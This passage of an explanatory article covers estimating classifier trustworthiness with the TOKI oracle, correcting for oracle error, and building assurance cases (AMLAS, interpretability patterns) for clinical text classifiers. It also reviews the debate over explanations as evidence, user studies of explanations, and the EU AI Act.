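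The paper describes the method as preliminary and lists several unsolved problems, including how to estimate the operational profile for complex inputs. Like TestifAI, the method can miss shortcuts, because the cell around a picture of a wolf in snow contains only pictures with snow.

### Correcting for the oracle's mistakes

The calculations so far assume that the tester can recognise every failure. A trustworthiness oracle can't, so the share of predictions it flags is not the share that are untrustworthy. On the data set that Tung and colleagues labelled themselves, TOKI had a sensitivity of 0.938 and a specificity of 0.737. It therefore flags 73.7% of untrustworthy predictions and, wrongly, 6.2% of trustworthy ones. If a share *p* of the correct predictions is untrustworthy, the share it flags is

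flagged = 0.737 × *p* + 0.062 × (1 − *p*)

Solving for *p* gives

*p* = (flagged − 0.062) / (0.737 − 0.062)

If TOKI flags 10% of predictions, *p* is 0.038 / 0.675, or 5.6%. Out of 1,000 correct predictions, about 56 would be untrustworthy. TOKI would flag about 41 of them, along with 59 trustworthy ones. Epidemiologists make the same correction when they use an imperfect test to estimate how common a disease is.

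The estimate is much less certain than it looks, because the specificity was measured on only 19 untrustworthy predictions and has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.51 to 0.88. The sensitivity was measured on 226 predictions and has an interval of about 0.90 to 0.96. The table shows how each range affects the estimate when TOKI flags 10% of predictions.

| Sensitivity | Specificity | Estimated share untrustworthy |
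|---|---|---|
| 0.938 | 0.737 | 5.6% |
| 0.938 | 0.88 | 4.6% |
| 0.938 | 0.51 | 8.5% |
| 0.96 | 0.737 | 8.6% |
| 0.90 | 0.737 | 0% |

The sensitivity matters more here, even though it is based on many more cases. When only 10% of predictions are flagged, a small change in the false-alarm rate can account for most or even all of the flags. If both rates are at the unfavourable ends of their intervals, the share of untrustworthy predictions could be about 13%.

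TOKI's rates also vary between datasets. The same 10% would imply that 5.7% of predictions are untrustworthy with its rates for the mental health posts, and 12.1% with its rates for the film reviews and newsgroup posts in Dong Nguyen's data. A tester with a new classifier doesn't know which rates apply and would have to label some of its predictions by hand to find out.

False alarms also prevent direct use of the 3/*n* rule. TOKI would flag about 19 out of 300 predictions even if none were untrustworthy. If a person read those 19 explanations and found that every flag was a false alarm, the upper bound on the rate of untrustworthy predictions that TOKI can detect would be 1%. Dividing by the specificity accounts for those it misses and raises the bound to about 1.4%, or 2% if the specificity is only 0.51.

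### Rare groups and changed conditions

A low overall failure rate can hide a high one in a small group. Suppose 1% of a hospital's X-rays come from a portable machine, and a classifier fails on every one of them. A random sample of 300 X-rays has a 5% chance of containing none from that machine, so 300 passes don't completely rule this out. A sample of 3,000 would contain about 30. If all 30 passed, the upper bound on the failure rate would still be about 10% for the portable machine, compared with 0.1% for all X-rays together.

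To show that the failure rate for the portable machine is below 1%, the tester needs about 300 X-rays from that machine. A random sample would have to contain about 30,000 X-rays to include that many. Selecting the machine's X-rays directly requires far fewer, but the tester has to know that the machine might matter. With shortcuts, the group that matters is often the one where the shortcut is missing or points to the wrong class, and testers can't select that group until they suspect the shortcut.

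For the same reason, many trustworthy predictions in testing do not establish global trustworthiness. A classifier may rely on sensible words in long posts but on "Posting" in short ones. If the test data contains few short posts, nearly every prediction will be judged trustworthy.

A change in how a classifier is used can also invalidate a test result, even if the classifier stays the same. In the three-cell example, suppose the probabilities change from 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05 to 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30. The failure rate rises from 1.3% to 6.3%, because rare inputs have become common. A tester who kept the results for each cell could calculate this without running new tests. Zhao and colleagues suggest estimating the profile continuously from live inputs, which need no labels for this purpose, and watching for sudden changes.

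Reweighting works only if the new inputs resemble ones the tester has already checked. No number of tests on newsgroup posts with headers could have bounded the failure rate for webpages, which have no such headers.

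## What can tests and explanations support in an assurance case?

Before a hospital uses a classifier, someone has to decide whether the evidence is good enough for that particular use. Engineers in fields such as rail transport and nuclear power set out the reasoning for such decisions in an assurance case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptable for a stated use. When the claim is about safety, they call it a safety case. It has four main parts:

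- **Claim:** what the developer wants others to accept.
- **Context:** the system, users and conditions to which the claim applies.
- **Argument:** the reasons why the evidence supports the claim, including any assumptions.
- **Evidence:** test results, reviews, records and other documents.

Engineers often draw an assurance case as a diagram that splits the main claim into smaller claims until each is directly supported by evidence. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* that the argument holds only while the context it assumes remains true.

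### A small case for a clinical classifier

Suppose a clinic wants a text classifier to mark referral letters from family doctors "urgent" or "routine". A nurse will read the urgent letters the same day and all the others within a week. The main claim might be that the classifier marks no more than 2% of urgent letters "routine", for typed letters from local doctors. The nurse is part of the context, because a limit of 2% would be much harder to defend if nobody read the routine letters. (All the numbers in this example are invented.)

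The developer starts with accuracy. The classifier misses four of 500 urgent letters, or 0.8%. The 95% upper confidence bound on the miss rate is about 1.8%. This supports the claim directly, but only for letters like those in the sample. Of the 500 letters, 200 arrived on a standard form headed "Outpatient Services", which local doctors use mostly for urgent cases. The classifier may have learned to recognise the heading, and the clinic could redesign the form at any time.

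The developer then runs a trustworthiness oracle on the 496 correct predictions. It flags 45, and a clinician who reads the explanations for those predictions finds that 20 point mainly to the heading. The developer can then investigate whether the classifier relies on the heading. If the oracle had flagged nothing, the case would be harder to judge, because the oracle misses some bad reasons and the explanations may not show what the classifier used.

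To test the suspicion, the developer intervenes by deleting the heading from the 200 letters, and the classifier now marks 11 of them "routine". The rest contain enough clinical detail to keep their label. If the four original misses were all among the other 300 letters, there are now 15 misses out of 500, or 3%, so the claim would fail if the heading disappeared.

The developer could retrain the classifier or narrow the claim to letters on the current form. Retraining produces a new classifier, so the developer has to repeat all the tests, including the one for accuracy. Even if the new classifier passes, someone could object that it may rely on another shortcut that nobody thought to edit out.

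Monitoring can catch some of what the tests miss. The nurse eventually reads every letter, so the clinic will learn of each missed case within a week. But if 40 urgent letters arrive each month, a classifier that misses 1% of them will miss at least one letter in about a third of months, compared with 87% of months for a classifier that misses 5%. A single miss is therefore weak evidence that something has changed, and by the time the clinic is sure, several patients may have waited too long. Counting the letters that arrive on the old form would give an earlier warning and would not require labels. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a literature review, describes systems in which monitoring results trigger new safety evaluations and updates to the evidence.

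In this example, a classifier that relied on the heading could meet the 2% limit indefinitely if the form never changed. Evidence about the classifier's reasons belongs in the assurance case because it helps to predict which changes in the letters would make the accuracy result invalid.

### AMLAS

AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) is the University of York's method for building a safety case for a machine learning component. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, divide the work into six stages:

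1. Define the component's role, its environment and the safety requirements that the wider system places on it.
2. Translate these into requirements that developers can measure on the model.
3. Set requirements for the data, then collect and check it.
4. Train the model and test it on data kept out of training.
5. Verify the model on further data that the developers have not seen.
6. Install the model in the system and test it there.

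Each AMLAS stage comes with an argument pattern, a reusable argument with blanks for the details of the system. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), which presents a safety case for a pedestrian emergency braking component, counts 34 pieces of safety evidence in the full process.

Paterson and colleagues illustrate the second stage with a self-driving car that has to stop at stop signs. The car's detector must find a sign in at least 95% of video frames within 80 metres, report a nonexistent sign in fewer than 1% of frames, and place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position. They translate these three requirements into one, a mean average precision of at least 0.90. This measure combines missed signs, false detections and errors in position, so detectors with different mixtures of errors could reach 0.90. The developer therefore has to show that a detector with this score also meets the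 three original requirements. The score must also stay above 0.90 in rain, fog and glare, and when a sign is damaged or partly hidden.

AMLAS always requires evidence of performance and robustness. It treats interpretability, meaning how well people can understand the model, as a safety requirement only if the developer can link it clearly to a safety outcome. To verify interpretability, Hawkins and colleagues suggest generating explanations in the real application and asking experts to evaluate them. Their example is a system for diagnosing eye disease, which draws a map of the tissue in a scan before it gives a diagnosis. Testers could show clinicians the maps without the diagnoses. This could provide evidence that the clinicians understand the maps, but the second half of the system could still produce a wrong diagnosis from a clear map.

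A developer can address shortcuts within AMLAS without using explanations as evidence. The third stage requires data that is relevant, complete, accurate and balanced, and a balanced set of letters would include enough urgent ones without the form. AMLAS also requires developers to add a safety requirement if they discover hazardous behaviour that nobody could have foreseen at the level of the whole system. For the clinic, this might be that deleting the heading must not change an urgent letter's classification to routine. Every safety requirement needs at least one verification activity, so the developer would then have to test the classifier on letters with the heading deleted. Even if an explanation led to the requirement, the classifier's behaviour on those letters would be the evidence that the requirement is met.

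### Explanations as evidence of good reasons

Safety engineers normally check software against a specification, but a machine learning system often has no clear specification, and people can't inspect what it has learned. In *The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare*, Jia and colleagues (2021) argue that explanations can fill part of this gap. Their example is a system that helps doctors decide when to take a patient off a ventilator.

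They accept explanations as evidence that the inputs the model relies on are clinically associated with the outcome, and that the model is robust. They include this evidence in a worked safety argument, but conclude that explanations alone are not sufficient to assure safety.

TOKI checks something close to clinical association when it compares the words in an explanation with keywords for the class. However, an input can be clinically relevant and still affect the prediction in a dangerous way. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026) describes a case from 2015 in which a model learned that patients with asthma had a lower risk of complications. These patients usually received more aggressive care, which the model did not take into account. Someone who used the model to decide who needed care could have sent high-risk patients home.

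An oracle that only checked relevance might approve this model, because asthma matters to a patient with a lung infection. Held-out accuracy might not reveal the problem, since the test patients would have received the same extra care. A clinician would have to notice that asthma lowered the predicted risk when it should raise it. A claim of clinical association therefore needs both a list of the important inputs and evidence about the direction of each input's effect.

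*An Assurance Case Pattern for the Interpretability of Machine Learning* (Ward and Habli, 2020) sets out what a developer must show before claiming that a model is "sufficiently interpretable". The explanation method must be of the right type and faithful enough to the model. The explanations must reach the right people at the right time and place, in a form they can understand. For example, a doctor may need an explanation with every diagnosis, while an accident investigator may need one only after a crash.

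Ward and Habli apply the pattern to the same eye disease system. Clinicians can follow the system's logic because they also examine the tissue before making a diagnosis. Ward and Habli call this explanation faithful by definition, since it shows the system's own logic. But the system consists of two neural networks, one that maps the tissue and one that makes a diagnosis from the map, and nobody has explained either. If the second network relied on a shortcut in the maps, such as a border that appears only in scans from one machine, the claim about the system's logic would still be true. The claim is sound as worded, but a reader could easily mistake it for a claim about the reasons behind each diagnosis.

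### Evidence, debugging aid or false reassurance?

Researchers disagree about how much weight explanations deserve. Ward's *Interpretability requirements*, guidance published by the University of York, describes interpretability as one way to provide assurance that a system is safe enough. In response to this kind of argument, the 2020 survey *The role of explainability in creating trustworthy artificial intelligence for health care* states that a model can have the desired properties without being explainable, and that the benefits of explainability still have to be proven in practice. A model can indeed be reliable even if nobody understands it, but an assurance case also has to give people good grounds for believing that the model is reliable, and explanations might contribute to those grounds.

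A more modest case for explanations is that they help with debugging. *Artificial Intelligence-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025) lists debugging and improving product efficiency among the ways data scientists and developers use explainable models. Ward and Habli also recommend using explanations during development to find weaknesses in the data and the model, though they don't limit explanations to this role.

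An explanation doesn't need to be as reliable for debugging, because the developer can check what it suggests. If it wrongly indicates that the classifier relies on the heading on the clinic's form, the developer will delete the heading, see no change, and have lost an hour. But when the classifier relies on a shortcut and the explanation shows only clinical words, the developer has nothing to check and the shortcut stays in the model. An explanation that reveals a problem can therefore be useful even if the method is unreliable, but one that reveals no problem can be trusted only as much as the method itself.

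In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2019) argues that an explanation of an opaque model must be wrong in some cases, because an explanation that was always right would be equivalent to the model and could replace it. She concludes that developers should use models that people can understand directly. Hawkins and colleagues partly agree, noting that decision trees may be more appropriate than neural networks for some medical predictions because clinicians can follow them. Jia and colleagues discuss Rudin's objection but still see a role for explanations as one kind of evidence among several.

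A readable model would help the clinic. If the classifier were a list of weighted words, anyone could see that "Outpatient" had a high weight, without worrying whether an explanation was faithful to the model. But someone would still have to notice the word among thousands of others and recognise that it was a bad reason for a prediction. TOKI's comparison with keywords could be more reliable on such a list than on LIME's approximations.

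Other critics worry about how people respond to explanations. *Responsible and Regulatory Conform Machine Learning for Medicine* (2021) warns that methods such as LIME can be inaccurate and misleading, and recommends using them only with great care in medicine. *The Human Body is a Black Box* (2019), a paper about a sepsis detection system, questions whether clinicians have the technical knowledge to interrogate and debug a model through its explanations. *The Impact of Explainable Machine Learning on Innovation in Healthcare* (Dekker, 2022) calls explainability a "harmful distraction" from patient safety.

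Dekker's objection is strongest when explanations replace other tests. In the clinic's case, the explanations led the developer to an edit that exposed a serious weakness. They would have been a distraction if the developer had shown the hospital a few sensible examples and skipped the edit. So the disagreement is partly about which claim an explanation should support. The evidence on faithfulness is too weak for explanations alone to establish that a model uses good reasons, but they can justify a closer look at a particular input.

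### How explanations affect the decision

In *Effect of Errors on the Evaluation of Machine Learning Systems*, Bracamonte, Hidano and Kiyomoto (2022) tested whether people notice a classifier's bad reasons when deciding whether to accept it. They used a film review classifier that was right 89% of the time but often treated the word "recommend" as a sign of a negative review, whatever the context.

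In the first experiment, 289 online workers saw the classifier's accuracy and its predictions for four reviews. LIME highlighted the important words in each review. None of the workers considered themselves experts in machine learning. Some saw "recommend" highlighted as a negative word in all four reviews, while others saw a different mistake in each explanation. The researchers also varied whether all, half or none of the four predictions were correct.

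People who saw the repeated mistake were less willing to recommend the classifier (p = 0.006), but the effect was small. The type of mistake in the explanations accounted for about 3% of the variation in their answers, compared with 22% for the number of wrong predictions. The repeated mistake had no significant effect on people's reported trust in the classifier (p = 0.074), so a survey only about trust might have missed the effect on their willingness to recommend it.

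In the second experiment, 277 people chose between this classifier and another that was right 87% of the time. Fewer people chose the more accurate one when its explanations showed the repeated mistake, and more people gave the highlighted words as their reason. They were clearly using the explanations, but they may not have chosen the better classifier. The less accurate one also had faults, though not with the word "recommend", and the experiment did not test which would work better on new reviews.

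A third experiment, with 57 people, used a different fault, in which the classifier treated the word "women" as negative. Some participants called the classifier sexist. Every participant saw the same fault, so the experiment can't show how much the fault affected their choices.

Every participant saw some mistakes in the explanations, so the study compares repeated mistakes with scattered ones. It doesn't show how people would respond to explanations without mistakes, or to no explanations. The researchers also picked the examples by hand. If a fault appeared in 5% of a classifier's explanations, a random set of four would include it at least twice only about 1.4% of the time, and most reviewers would never see a pattern.

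Automated testing could help because a program can search thousands of explanations and group those that contain the same suspicious word. Bracamonte and colleagues suggest a similar method, using a dictionary to flag explanations in which a positive or neutral word counts as negative. A reviewer could then see the repeated mistake and how often it occurs, instead of a few examples that the developer chose.

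Explanations can also make reviewers less careful. Bracamonte and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Kaur and others in which even data scientists trusted explanation tools too much and did not suspect errors in the models. Similarly, in Adebayo and colleagues' user study, explanations did not help people who had not been warned about shortcuts. An assurance case that includes example explanations should therefore state how the developer selected them and how many others the oracle flagged.

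### What laws and standards require

The EU AI Act sets requirements for "high-risk" AI systems, which include many medical uses. Article 13 requires a system to be transparent enough that the organisations using it can interpret its output and use it appropriately. The system's instructions for use must describe, where applicable, its ability to provide information that helps explain its output. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and the instructions must state the accuracy and how the developer measured it.

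Neither article requires evidence that correct predictions are based on relevant information. A developer could comply with Article 13 by providing clear explanations of a classifier that uses a shortcut. Robustness tests under Article 15 might expose the shortcut indirectly if they include inputs that lack it.

These requirements do not apply yet. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026), an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to December 2, 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act, which include emergency patient triage, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices.

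Ward and Habli note that lawyers also disagree about whether the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people a right to an explanation of automated decisions. According to *DEMM-Bench* (2026), guidance from the UK Information Commissioner's Office describes the explanation of AI systems in terms of claims, arguments and evidence, much like an assurance case.

ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 specification for AI in road vehicles, covers assurance arguments, so a carmaker could include evidence about a model's reasons in that argument. ISO/IEC TS 4213 covers measuring classifier performance, and a newer series, ISO/IEC 42119, covers testing AI systems. None of these standards requires a trustworthiness test like TOKI's. A developer who includes one has to explain in the assurance case what it adds to the required evidence of accuracy and robustness.
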